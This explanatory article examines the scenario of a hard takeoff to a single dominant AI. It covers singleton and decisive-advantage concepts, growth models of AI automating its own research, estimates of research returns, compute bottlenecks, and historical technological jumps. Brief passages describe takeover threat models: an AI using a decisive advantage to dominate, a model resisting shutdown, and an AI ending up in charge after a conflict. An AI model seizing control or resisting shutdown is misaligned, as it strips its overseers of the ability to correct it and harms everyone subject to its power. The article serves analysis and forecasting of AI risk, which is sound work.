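# Hard takeoff to a single dominant AI: the scenario and the evidence that could establish it

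## The scenario, its alternatives and the claims that separate them

A hard takeoff to a single dominant AI is a possible future in which artificial intelligence improves so quickly that one system, or the group that controls it, gains lasting power over everyone else before any rival can catch up. In the usual version, an AI system that can do the work of AI researchers helps build a better system, which helps build a better one still. Within days or months, the developer that started first has technology that no other company or state can match. People who study the idea disagree about nearly every step, from how fast AI could improve to whether a lead in AI would give anyone power over armies and governments.

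The statistician I. J. Good described the first half of the scenario in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people at all such activities could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good called the first such machine "the last invention that man need ever make". In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated in a long series of blog posts whether one project could improve itself that abruptly and outstrip the rest of the world. Their publisher collected the exchange as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), "foom" being slang for the sudden jump. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the scenario most of its present vocabulary in the book *Superintelligence* (2014). The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano made the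 best-known case for a gradual takeoff in *Takeoff speeds* (2018). Christiano argued that a slightly worse version of a technology is easier to build than the full version, so somebody will build the worse version first, and it will already transform the world. Christiano still gave the sudden version about one chance in three, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

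### Singleton and decisive strategic advantage

Bostrom's *What is a Singleton?* (2005, printed in a philosophy journal in 2006) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. This agency can prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and can control the major features of its domain, including taxation and the division of territory.

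The definition of a singleton is much wider than "world government". A democratic world republic, a global dictatorship, a superintelligent machine that nobody could thwart and a self-enforcing moral code would all qualify. Bostrom imagined a moral code whose followers favour one another. Once enough people have adopted it, the holdouts do better by joining, and the code comes to coordinate the whole world without a ruler. A singleton may also enforce only a few background conditions and otherwise leave its inhabitants alone.

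All these arrangements could solve problems that independent powers struggle to solve, such as arms races. But when one state among many goes bad, its neighbours may overtake or invade it, and its people may leave. A bad singleton would have no neighbours to overtake or invade it, and its people would have nowhere else to go. Bostrom thought it more likely than not that life originating on Earth would eventually form a singleton of some kind, partly because human organisation has grown from bands to city-states to nation states and international bodies. A singleton could form without a hard takeoff, so evidence for his forecast is not evidence for a hard takeoff.

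A decisive strategic advantage, as Bostrom defined it in his 2014 book, is a lead in technology and other resources large enough to achieve complete world domination. An agent could have this advantage and decline to use it, so the advantage does not guarantee a singleton. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage* adds that the advantage is relative to the opposition, since a weapon that would have conquered the world in the year 1000 might achieve little today. Domination can also require more than the ability to destroy the world, because a group with that ability may still be unable to survive retaliation.

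A very capable AI also does not guarantee anyone the advantage. In *Superintelligence 7*, one of a series of reading notes on Bostrom's book, Katja Grace (2014) pointed out that all the copies of an AI together might outperform humanity while different owners direct different copies, so the copies would not form a single strategic unit. Grace regarded such divided control as usual for new technology. The alternative to a singleton is a multipolar outcome, in which several AI systems, companies or states keep enough power to check one another.

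### How fast is fast

Bostrom classified takeoffs by how long a machine takes to go from roughly human level to radical superintelligence. In the scheme that Grace summarised in *Superintelligence 6* (2014), a fast takeoff lasts minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. The scheme focused on duration because it determines how much time is left for a response, and governments that could legislate over decades could do almost nothing over a weekend.

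The meanings of "fast" and "slow" have since shifted. Ajeya Cotra's post for Planned Obsolescence, *Not all short timelines are created equal*, describes a fast view in which full automation of AI research leads within months to AI far beyond human understanding. That AI then takes only months, weeks or days to produce technology that people would have taken centuries to develop. In the post's slow view, the feedback is delayed until robots also automate the physical side of the industry, and the world becomes unrecognisable "within a matter of years". Much of the current dispute over "fast" and "slow" would therefore fall within Bostrom's moderate band. Cotra suspects that most people who doubt the danger expect a modest boost to research and no takeoff at all.

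Christiano defined slow takeoff in terms of economic growth rather than calendar time to advanced AI. World output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. Even a slow takeoff would therefore be faster than any growth in economic history. The LessWrong post *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* argues that superhuman systems may arrive sooner if AI contributes to AI development early and smoothly than if a long lull precedes a sharp jump. Tom Davidson's *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff* distinguishes how fast AI capabilities improve from how fast their effects reach the world, and those two speeds could differ a good deal.

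Writers measure takeoff speed in many different ways, so the safest definition is based on whether others can respond. A hard takeoff is a rise from roughly human-level to far superhuman AI that is too fast for rivals and institutions to respond to, which in practice means days to months. The LessWrong wiki's entry *AI takeoff* gives nearly the same range, "minutes, days, or months".

### Rule by an AI and rule through an AI

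The dominant party might be the AI system itself, if its builders handed over control or lost it, or it might be the people whose orders the system follows. Grace's notes distinguish the group that works on a project from the group that controls it. Thousands of engineers could build a system that only five people control.

Bostrom thought that a superintelligent AI with a decisive strategic advantage would be more likely to use it than a human group. Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover* illustrates the reasoning with the American plan, after the Second World War, to place nuclear technology under international control. When the plan failed, the United States did not go on to seize the world. People are wary of risking everything they have for an even chance of doubling it. An AI system may not share this caution, and Bostrom argued that it would also lack many of the other restraints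 on human groups.

The two forms of rule call for different evidence. An experiment in which a model resists shutdown bears on rule by an AI, while an audit showing that three executives can give a model secret instructions bears on rule by people. Neither is much evidence about how fast AI improves. In practice, the two forms could be hard to tell apart. In a comment under Grace's notes, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo sketched a takeover that looks like a war between human factions, in which an AI advises one side and somehow ends up in charge when the fighting stops.

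### Four combinations of speed and dominance

Speed and the number of winners are separate questions, and a short story for each combination makes this easier to see.

In a fast takeoff with one winner, for example, a company's model might take over all of the company's research in March. By May the model's successors are making discoveries that the human staff cannot follow, while the nearest competitor, six months behind, still works at the old pace. By autumn the company, or its AI, can disable any opponent's weapons. Cotra similarly argues in the Planned Obsolescence post that if a six-month lead in AI becomes a lead of centuries in weapons, the first country to get there can probably impose its will on the others.

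An equally fast takeoff could leave several projects level. In one such scenario, three companies in two countries automate their research within weeks of one another. They buy chips from the same supplier, engineers move between them, and they rent their best models to customers, including competitors. All three have far superhuman AI by autumn, and none can dictate to the rest. Ben Hoffman's *Paths to singleton* lists renting and leaks among the forces that would keep leading projects level. Hanson took a similar position in the debate, expecting very rapid growth that no single project would capture.

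A slow takeoff can also produce one winner. A state could gain a modest lead in AI, spend the proceeds on chips and power stations, and openly hold that lead for ten years. Its economy and armed forces would pull further ahead each year until the other states accepted its terms. Kokotajlo (2019) defended this possibility by analogy with historical cases in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*. In a later post, *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo conceded that a key argument was "importantly flawed" and offered an improved version, so the 2019 post is better as a statement of the possibility than as proof of it.

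In the remaining combination, change is slow and power stays divided. The United States and China open their AI research to each other's inspectors and agree to delay superintelligence, and the technology spreads over fifteen years, giving economies time to adjust. "AI 2040", a policy roadmap by Kokotajlo and co-authors that Lawfare discussed on its podcast, describes the two countries adopting this kind of transparency. *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, discusses a related ending in which several countries use advanced AI to broker a stable division of power. A body strong enough to enforce the treaty would itself be a singleton by Bostrom's definition, even though it would have arisen without conquest.

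### The four claims

The hard-takeoff singleton is the first of these stories, and it holds only if four things are true:

1. AI research feeds back on itself strongly enough to run away.
2. The leader's lead grows faster than rivals catch up.
3. The leader can turn that lead into control over everyone else.
4. That control lasts.

The feedback in the first claim is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do research that produces better AI systems, which then do more of that research. Some feedback of this sort is certain, so the question is how strong it is. An intelligence explosion is recursive self-improvement strong enough to compress years of AI progress into months or less. Grace gives an example of feedback too weak to do this, in which Google makes its search engine 10% faster. If employees spend about 0.5% of their working time on searches, the improvement saves 0.05% of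 that time, and the next improvement arrives 1.0005 times as fast. Bostrom uses the term *crossover* for the point beyond which a system's own actions drive most of its further improvement. Researchers use growth models to try to work out when the feedback becomes strong enough to cause an intelligence explosion.

Hanson doubted that it would do so inside a single project. He pointed to Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to use computers to build tools that would help his team build better ones. By 1968 the team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson concluded that useful tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community. Yudkowsky replied that the speed at which a project's output becomes its own input explained why human brains took over the world and Engelbart's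 team did not. The precedent is a weaker objection if AI can do a researcher's whole job, because Engelbart's tools only helped people who still had to do the thinking.

Grace laid out Bostrom's argument in ten steps and was unpersuaded too. She thought the most controversial step was the assumption that rapid progress before crossover either explodes by itself or means that crossover is near. Bostrom had also suggested that a human-level AI could suddenly become much smarter by reading the whole internet. A commenter on the same notes asked why such a system would not have read it already, on the way to human level. Language models later bore out this objection, because their developers trained them on vast amounts of internet text from the start.

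The second claim is about relative speed. The most capable developer's lead over the next can stay the same in months while growing enormously in capability. If two developers are on the same path, six months apart, and capability doubles every year, the leader is about 1.4 times as capable as the follower. If capability doubles every month, the leader is 64 times as capable. The first claim therefore supports the second, and Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* gives this widening gap as a reason why recursive self-improvement would make a winner-take-all result more likely.

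A hard takeoff does not guarantee that a single AI will dominate. In their debate, Hanson and Yudkowsky listed conditions that determine how far the best competitor gets ahead of the others. The gap widens when past wins help a competitor win again and when quality depends on a few crucial choices, and it narrows when competitors can copy one another or need one another's products. Hoffman adds that a project that sells each advance as soon as it can will improve its customers' capabilities along with its own, so the dangerous case is one where a project profits more from keeping its advances to itself than from selling them.

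Christiano quantified the third claim in a guest passage for Grace's notes. He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need something like a 10,000-fold rise in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world, which he considered conceivable but unlikely. Budgets have grown since 2014, and a team with more money would need a smaller increase. The estimate also applies only if the team has to win by producing more. In *Decisive Strategic Advantage without a Hard Takeoff (part 1)*, Kaj Sotala argued that an advantage in one offensive ability, such as biological warfare, might be enough if attack is easier than defence. The attacker would still have to run power stations and factories afterwards.

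The fourth claim, permanence, gets the least argument. *Paths to singleton* treats any established singleton as stable because it would have the motive and means to suppress challengers. Bostrom wrote more cautiously that a singleton *might* be perpetually stable if surveillance and other security technologies let it stop internal challenges. He also noted that wider use of cryptography could make centralised control harder. An AI that can copy itself may also avoid the problem of succession that human rulers face.

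### Probability and evidence

The probability of the scenario is the product of the probabilities of four claims, each conditional on the ones before it: that AI self-improvement becomes a runaway process, that the leading AI's advantage grows faster than rivals can close it, that this advantage gives it control, and that its control lasts. Someone who gives each claim a 70% chance should give the scenario about 24%. If each chance is 50%, the result is about 6%.

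The word "given" matters in that calculation because each probability must assume that the earlier claims are true. Suppose a forecaster sees a 30% chance of runaway feedback, and expects one developer to pull away in 20% of all futures but in 60% of those with runaway feedback. The first two claims then have an 18% chance of both being true (30% times 60%). Multiplying 30% by 20% would wrongly give 6%. Forecasters who split a scenario into steps will underestimate its probability if they ignore that the early steps make the later ones more likely.

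Evidence changes these probabilities through the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable an observation is if one hypothesis is true than if its rival is. Suppose a woman wakes up wondering whether it rained overnight. The forecast gave a one in four chance of rain, so the odds are 1 to 3. She sees that the street is wet, which is 90% likely after rain and 30% likely without it, since a cleaning truck often comes by. The likelihood ratio is 3, and multiplying the odds by it makes them even. Then she sees that the roof across the road is also wet, which is 90% likely after rain and perhaps 1% likely otherwise. That ratio is 90, so the odds rise to 90 to 1, a probability of about 99% that it rained.

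Quickly rising benchmark scores do little to distinguish a hard takeoff from the gradual takeoff that Christiano described. Both would produce them, so the likelihood ratio is close to one. Stronger evidence would be something that a gradual takeoff makes improbable, such as a leading project whose margin over its nearest rival doubles every month even though the rival has as many chips and as much money.

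A hard takeoff to a singleton can happen at most once, so its frequency can't be measured, and waiting for the event would settle the question too late for the answer to be much use. But the individual claims can be tested repeatedly on a smaller scale. Each new generation of AI systems is another chance to measure the feedback, and leads between developers open and close in public. This evidence could establish the scenario in the sense of bringing together people who started far apart. A combined likelihood ratio of 100 moves someone from 50% to 99%, and a sceptic from 5% to 84%, but it moves someone who began at 0.1% only to about 9%. Whether a given body of evidence counts as proof therefore depends partly on what people believed beforehand.

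Refuting the scenario takes less evidence than establishing it, because strong evidence against any one of the four claims makes the whole scenario unlikely, while strong evidence for the first still leaves the other three open. The claim that control lasts may never be established, because ten years of control by a singleton would be evidence only that control can last that long.

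## Mathematical models of AI improving AI

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom reduced the speed of a takeoff to a fraction:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the amount of design effort going into a system, weighted by its quality. Recalcitrance is how much of that effort it takes to gain one more unit of intelligence. If a system does its own design work, optimization power grows with its intelligence, so intelligence grows exponentially if recalcitrance stays constant. Bostrom also considered a case in which recalcitrance falls as the system gets smarter, so that intelligence grows at a rate proportional to its square. In his example, intelligence rises a thousandfold in 17.9 months and passes every finite level at month 18.

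Bostrom took the idea of falling recalcitrance from the history of computing. He supposed that capacity had doubled every 18 months while the effort behind it stayed roughly constant. The philosopher Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, replied that research effort had to increase eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014 to sustain Moore's law, the doubling of transistors on a chip about every two years. Hardware progress had become harder, so a realistic model of takeoff has to allow for ideas that get harder to find.

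### The standard model

Most recent models start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe research in a whole economy:

dA/dt = δ · L^λ · A^(1−β)

A is the level of technology. In models of AI it usually means software efficiency, which is the amount of useful work an AI system does with a given amount of computing power. dA/dt is the rate at which A rises, L is the amount of research labour, and δ (delta) is a constant that measures how productive each researcher is.

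The exponent λ (lambda) reflects how much researchers duplicate one another's work. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress. If λ is 0.5, doubling them makes progress only about 1.4 times as fast. The other exponent, β (beta), reflects how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0, a fixed team improves its software by the same percentage every year. If β is 1, that percentage halves whenever A doubles, so each doubling takes twice as long as the one before.

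A fixed team of people therefore slows down whenever β is above zero. Full automation changes this, because better software then adds researchers. Suppose AI systems can do everything that human researchers do, and a company has a fixed amount of computing power, C, to run them on. When its software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so L = C · A. Putting this into Jones's equation gives:

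dA/dt = δ · C^λ · A^(1+λ−β)

Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate, δ · C^λ · A^(λ−β). If λ is larger than β, this rate rises as A rises, because each improvement adds researchers faster than it uses up easy ideas. Growth then keeps accelerating even with no new chips. If β is larger, growth slows even though AI does all the research.

Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ−β), so the next doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long. If λ is 0.9, β is 0.4 and the first doubling takes a year, the second takes 8.5 months and the third takes six. The infinite sequence of doublings takes 41 months in total, at which point A would become infinite. If the values of λ and β are swapped, the second doubling takes 17 months and the third takes two years.

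Papers on the subject use the letter r for two different quantities. In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025), r is the ratio λ/β. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, r is the whole exponent, 1+λ−β. Both quantities pass 1 when λ equals β, but they usually differ elsewhere. If λ is 0.8 and β is 0.4, the ratio is 2 and the exponent is 1.4. Researchers call the ratio the returns to research effort, meaning the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles.

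The returns determine whether growth runs away, but not how quickly. If λ is 1 and β is 0.5, the returns are 2 and each doubling takes 71% as long as the last. If λ is 0.2 and β is 0.1, the returns are still 2, but each doubling takes 93% as long as the last.

Automation would also bring a sudden jump in the number of researchers. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates the size of the jump from OpenAI's computing power, which can generate about ten trillion tokens (fragments of words) a day. A model uses about 500,000 tokens on a task that takes a researcher a working day, so OpenAI could run the equivalent of about 20 million researchers, compared with the thousands that leading AI companies employ. The paper gives a range of 2 million to 200 million, assuming that expert-level AI costs no more to run than today's models.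 Even if β exceeded λ, a jump of this size could make progress very fast for a while.

### Estimates of the returns

Eth and Davidson estimated the returns by comparing how fast software improves with how fast the number of researchers grows. If efficiency doubles twice while research effort doubles once, the returns are 2. In image recognition, for example, the computing power needed to run a system at a given accuracy fell to one eighteenth between 2012 and 2017, so efficiency doubled about every 15 months. They concluded that efficiency was probably growing faster than research effort across several areas of software, which would put the returns above 1.

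*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) uses the number of published papers as a stand-in for research effort in three fields of AI. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) draws on computer vision, and an earlier estimate by Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho uses computer chess. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) collects these results and adds a new one based on the falling cost of running language models and the cost of training AI systems. Most of the ranges below are 90% or 95% intervals.

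| Source | Data | Central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | Several areas of software | None given | 1 to 4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Tadepalli | Running and training costs | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

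Most of the central estimates are a little above 1, and most of the ranges include values both above and below 1. All of the estimates come from years when computing power grew quickly, which is a weakness. Some software improvements do little on small systems and a great deal on large ones, so growth in computing power can look like progress in software. Tadepalli cites a study that traced a 6,930-fold gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Changes whose benefit depends on scale accounted for a factor of 2,700, which leaves a factor of about 2.6 from other changes. With a fixed stock of chips, the returns could be much lower than the historical figures.

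Other errors push the estimates down. Ho and Whitfill point out that AI companies borrow ideas from academic research, where staff and computing power have probably grown more slowly. Counting that research would lower the measured growth in effort and raise the estimated returns. Most estimates also ignore improvements made after a model's main training run.

Chan and colleagues worked out what the estimates would mean if they held after full automation. They averaged Ho and Whitfill's figures to get a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, so each doubling would take about 76% as long as the last. With an initial doubling time of 4.5 months, AI progress would be ten times as fast as today after about 17 months.

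But a λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of progress, while the standard model caps λ at 1 because researchers duplicate work. If λ is 1 and the ratio of λ to β stays the same, the tenfold speed-up takes about 23 months. If λ is 1 and β stays at 1.01, there is no speed-up. Historical growth rates give a more reliable estimate of the ratio than of either exponent, so the 17-month figure is an illustration rather than a forecast.

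Davidson and Houlden allowed for more of this uncertainty. They thought it about 60% likely that a software intelligence explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about 20% likely that it would compress more than ten years into that time. They called their model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and put little faith in its specific numbers.

### When people still do some of the work

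These calculations assume that AI can already do every research task. Tadepalli modelled the period before that, when people still do some of the tasks. The standard model treats researchers as interchangeable, so in it enough first-year students could outdo a great scientist. Tadepalli avoided this by separating *capability*, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from *efficiency*, how much of that work each unit of computing power does.

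Runaway growth is possible only if AI's efficiency and capability both improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, AI finishes its own tasks almost instantly, but progress is still limited by how fast people finish theirs. If only capability improves, AI can do more and more tasks, but a fixed number of AI workers has to be divided among them.

Tadepalli estimated progress in capability from the time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that a model completes half the time. The nonprofit evaluator METR found that this length had doubled about every 131 days since 2023. From the mix of short and long tasks in METR's tests, Tadepalli calculated that each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the work that still needs people. On that basis, the returns for capability are 3.45, well above the threshold of 1. The returns for efficiency are only 1.07.

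Tadepalli then drew all the inputs at random from their plausible ranges 200,000 times, and growth ran away in 49% of the draws. That figure is not the probability of an intelligence explosion, because the ranges reflect disagreement among sources and METR's 96 tasks stand in for the whole of AI research. The more useful result is that the rate of efficiency progress mattered most. Growth never ran away when efficiency progress was in its slowest fifth, but did 85% of the time when it was in its fastest fifth. Knowing this rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty, more than knowing all the other inputs combined.

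### The compute bottleneck

Tadepalli's model leaves out experiments. AI researchers would need chips both to run on and to test their ideas, and millions of them sharing a fixed supply might spend most of their time waiting for results. According to the compute bottleneck objection, this shortage would stop an intelligence explosion however clever the researchers were.

The objection depends on how well thinking can replace experiments, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). If σ is above 1, researchers can make up for a lack of experiments by thinking harder, for example about which experiments to run. If σ is below 1, extra thinking helps less and less, until the number of experiments limits progress.

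*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) derives the resulting conditions for runaway growth. If σ is above 1, the condition is still that λ exceeds β. If σ is below 1, growth runs away only when β is negative, meaning that ideas get *easier* to find as research goes on. A fixed team of people could then set off the explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

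The estimate of σ, which measures how easily a company can replace people with chips, comes from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. When computing power gets cheaper relative to wages, a company with a high σ will buy far more chips per employee, while one that needs chips and people in fixed proportions will hardly change the mix.

Whitfill and Wu first measured computing power and found a σ of 2.58, which suggested that computing power and researchers are good substitutes. They then reasoned that experiments have to grow along with the models they are meant to improve, so they counted how many experiments a company could run at close to the size of its main models. This time σ was −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that more work by researchers cannot make up for a lack of experiments.

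The answers differ because they depend on which price is measured. Computing power became much cheaper relative to wages, and companies spent a growing share of their budgets on it, as buyers do when one input can easily replace another. But models grew faster than prices fell, so a full-size experiment cost more each year relative to a researcher's wage. Companies still spent a growing share on experiments, as buyers do with something they cannot do without.

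The data are too thin to settle which version is right. Whitfill and Wu based their estimates of research computing on a press report that OpenAI spent one third as much on it as on training in 2024, and they applied this fraction to every company in every year. This assumption makes the number of full-size experiments constant, and they acknowledge that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. The first estimate is sensitive to how they calculated the price of computing power. A different method lowered σ from 2.58 to 0.89, slightly below the point at which the conclusion reverses.

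Ho and Whitfill also considered an intermediate case in which σ is exactly 1. In this case, more researchers always help, but less than they would if experiments grew too. Based on companies' spending, they estimated computing power's contribution to research at about two thirds, which cuts the returns to a third of their original value. Their estimate for language models falls from 1.89 to 0.63, which is too low to sustain an intelligence explosion.

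Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms have historically also reduced the computing power experiments need. Whitfill and Wu answer that the same algorithms also improve the main models, so an experiment at the same relative scale still needs the same share of the chips. A better way around the bottleneck would be to learn more from small experiments. If a test at a thousandth of full size reliably predicts full-size results, a company can run a thousand times as many tests. But each improvement of this kind would give only one boost, so AI researchers would have to keep getting better at predicting from small tests.

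### Why growth need not reach infinity

In the standard model, each improvement immediately helps produce the next. But real AI systems improve in rounds, and researchers must design a change, train a model, test it and put it to work before it can help with the next round. Ord showed in August 2026 that this delay changes the mathematics.

Suppose each round of improvement takes six months and adds the square of the current capability. A system that starts at level 2 gains 4 in the first round, reaching level 6, then reaches 42 after two rounds and 1,806 after three. This growth eventually outpaces any exponential, but capability never becomes infinite, because only finitely many rounds fit before any given date and each adds a finite amount. With the same squared growth, the standard model's continuous equation would reach infinity after three months.

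A vertical asymptote therefore requires infinitely many rounds in a finite time. This is possible only if the generation time, the time for one round of the loop, shrinks towards zero quickly enough. Rounds of 1 year, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on shrink too slowly, because their total length grows without limit. If the first round lasts a year and each later round is half as long as the one before, they all fit within two years.

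If rounds shorten enough for infinitely many to fit into a finite time, the size of the improvement in each one hardly matters. Adding a single point per round is enough to reach infinity, and so are shrinking improvements if their sum has no limit. If the rounds don't shorten, no improvement per round is large enough to reach infinity in a finite time. Ord concludes that a strong feedback loop would normally produce growth that is faster than any exponential but has no asymptote. Such growth is impossible in the standard model, where any growth faster than an exponential leads to an asymptote.

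Generation times are unlikely to approach zero. A training run for a leading model can take three months or more, and new chip-making equipment can take decades to develop. An AI system can rewrite the instructions and tools around a model in seconds, but the gains from doing so would probably run out soon without changes to the model itself. Ord expects growth to speed up as AI takes over the work and shortens each generation, then to become exponential at a much faster rate once generations cannot get any shorter. Growth would eventually level off as AI approached some limit on intelligence or efficiency.

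This removes from the hard-takeoff claim the date on which the equations reach infinity, which few researchers took literally. It also means that a schedule such as the 17 months Chan and colleagues calculated needs to be checked against the length of a round, because the last of their nine doublings takes about two weeks and a training run takes months. The schedule could still hold if a single late round produced several doublings, or if developers found ways to keep improving a model without retraining it from scratch.

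A hard takeoff remains possible because it does not require infinite growth. In the example above, three rounds were enough for a 900-fold gain. Ord adds that a constant tenfold speed-up, with no further acceleration, would fit a decade of AI progress into every year. He also shows that capability growing by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after is not necessarily heading for an asymptote, so early measurements cannot establish which kind of growth is under way.

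### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad doubts the growth assumptions as a whole. He grants that AI may reach human level but objects to the claim that it would then rapidly become hundreds or thousands of times as intelligent as people.

He starts from the premise that such a claim is extraordinary and needs correspondingly strong evidence. Fast growth often stops. A famous 1960 article extrapolated the accelerating growth of the world's population and found that it would become infinite in 2026, but growth slowed within decades. The same example also supports Ord's view of these models. By one estimate, population growth had been accelerating for most of the past million years, so a curve can fit for a very long time before it fails. A hard takeoff only requires the curve to hold while AI goes from human level to far above human level.

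Thorstad's second objection is that good ideas become harder to find. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty approved drugs in the United States, and by the 2000s it produced fewer than one. The standard model already includes this effect as β, so what matters is whether λ is larger than β. Moore's law is weak support for this objection. Transistor counts doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014, while research effort rose eighteenfold, or about four doublings. Each doubling of effort thus produced around 5 doublings of transistor counts, a return far above the threshold. That effort included equipment as well as people, so the returns to labour alone were lower.

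*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) also accepts that research gets harder, and estimates that a hundredfold increase in research effort over a year would speed up progress only about thirtyfold. It still argues that AI could add effort fast enough to fit a century of technological progress into a decade, but warns that a shortage of physical labour for experiments would increasingly slow progress.

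The objection from bottlenecks is harder to dismiss. Thorstad notes that if nine tenths of a process becomes instantaneous and the rest stays the same, the whole process is only ten times as fast. Tadepalli's partial answer is that growth can still run away if the share of work that needs people shrinks quickly enough. This does not address the bottleneck from experiments, on which Whitfill and Wu's evidence is mixed.

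Thorstad also expects physical limits to slow growth, since the smallest transistors are already about ten atoms across and new chip factories cost billions of dollars. These limits would eventually end an intelligence explosion, but they would prevent a hard takeoff only if they took effect before AI became far superhuman, and software can keep improving for a while on existing chips.

The last objection is that intelligence grows more slowly than the resources put into it. In chess and Go, exponential growth in computing power has produced only linear gains in Elo, the rating system that ranks players. If intelligence had kept pace with the number of transistors, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent between 1972 and 2022, which Thorstad finds implausible. Ord replies that Elo is a logarithmic scale. The same chess programs improved exponentially when measured by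 their odds of beating a given opponent.

This reply shows that the shape of a curve depends on the scale, but not which scale matters for AI research. The standard model avoids the problem by counting researchers instead of measuring how clever they are. Ord calls the result a "labour explosion", and Ho and Whitfill observe that infinitely many copies of GPT-2, a weak language model from 2019, would arguably achieve little. Thorstad is right that nobody has established how greater intelligence translates into faster research. The effect could be weaker or much stronger than the models assume.

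### What the models need, and what they leave out

The most valuable measurement would be how quickly AI becomes cheaper to run at a fixed level of performance, and how much research effort each gain takes. Researchers would need to measure this while computing power stays constant, because past growth in computing power distorts existing estimates. They would also need to know how well small experiments predict large ones, and how short a full round of improvement can become. AI companies hold most of the relevant data, including records of how much AI has already sped up their research. Chan and colleagues propose that governments require companies to report such figures, including how they divide their spending among staff, experiments and AI researchers.

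Even perfect measurements would not show whether one company would dominate, because the equations do not model competition between companies. The variable A could describe the software of one company or of the whole industry, and the same values of λ and β are as consistent with one company moving far ahead as with several advancing together.

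## Historical precedents for sudden jumps and lasting dominance

The growth equations don't settle how often technology has jumped ahead of its trend, or what the people who held a lead did with it. The largest collection of such jumps is *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), by the research group AI Impacts, which last updated it substantially in 2020.

### Jumps in technology

The researchers began with inventions that they or outside contributors suspected of causing a jump, then found historical data for 38 trends in about 21 areas, such as ship size and the speed of crossing the Atlantic. They measured each jump in years of normal progress. Suppose machines' performance was rising by 2 units a year and stood at 600 five years ago. If a new machine reaches 800 today, that is 100 years of normal progress in five years, a jump of 95 years. They called a jump large if it was at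 least 100 years, and robust if it fell clearly outside any plausible continuation of the old trend.

Ten events produced large, robust jumps: the Pyramid of Djoser, the giant steamship *Great Eastern*, the first two working transatlantic telegraph cables, the Paris Gun of the First World War, the first non-stop transatlantic flight, the George Washington Bridge, nuclear weapons, the intercontinental missile and a ceramic superconductor found in 1987. Another 53 events produced smaller or less certain jumps. About a third of the trends contained at least one large, robust jump, but AI Impacts treats this as a loose upper bound for similar technologies because the team looked for trends that seemed likely to jump.

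Some of the ten jumps happened when a technology crossed a threshold. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) gives the example of aeroplanes, which improved gradually from 1903 but could not compete for the Atlantic speed record until they could fly about 1,600 miles without landing. The first to do so, in 1919, was about four times as fast as the best ocean liner. Similarly, a ballistic missile has to travel at about 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic at all, so the first one to cross was bound to beat every aircraft by a wide margin. Anyone following the trend in rocket speeds could have predicted this. AI research may contain a similar threshold at the point where AI takes over the last tasks that limit research to human speed.

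Many jumps were in features that mattered little on their own. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, but it never filled its holds and lost money for years. Trends in a single feature of a product, such as a ship's size, averaged 4.6 jumps each, counting the less certain ones, while other trends averaged 0.7. Even nuclear weapons fit this pattern to some extent. Chemical explosives had taken about a thousand years to go from half the power of TNT to twice its power, weight for weight. The first atomic bombs were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT, but they were not clearly a cheaper way to produce an explosion. A sudden jump on one AI benchmark would therefore be weak evidence of a similar jump in what AI can do for its owner. The two AI trends in the collection, chess and image recognition, had no jumps equal to even ten years of progress, but that data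 ends before modern language models.

The size of a jump also depends on which curve the researchers expected growth to follow. If ship sizes were growing exponentially, the *Great Eastern* was about 400 years early. But the size of British warships had been following a steeper curve, which would have reached infinity in the late 1860s, and by that standard the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years early. That trend did not continue, and apparently nobody built a bigger ship for forty years.

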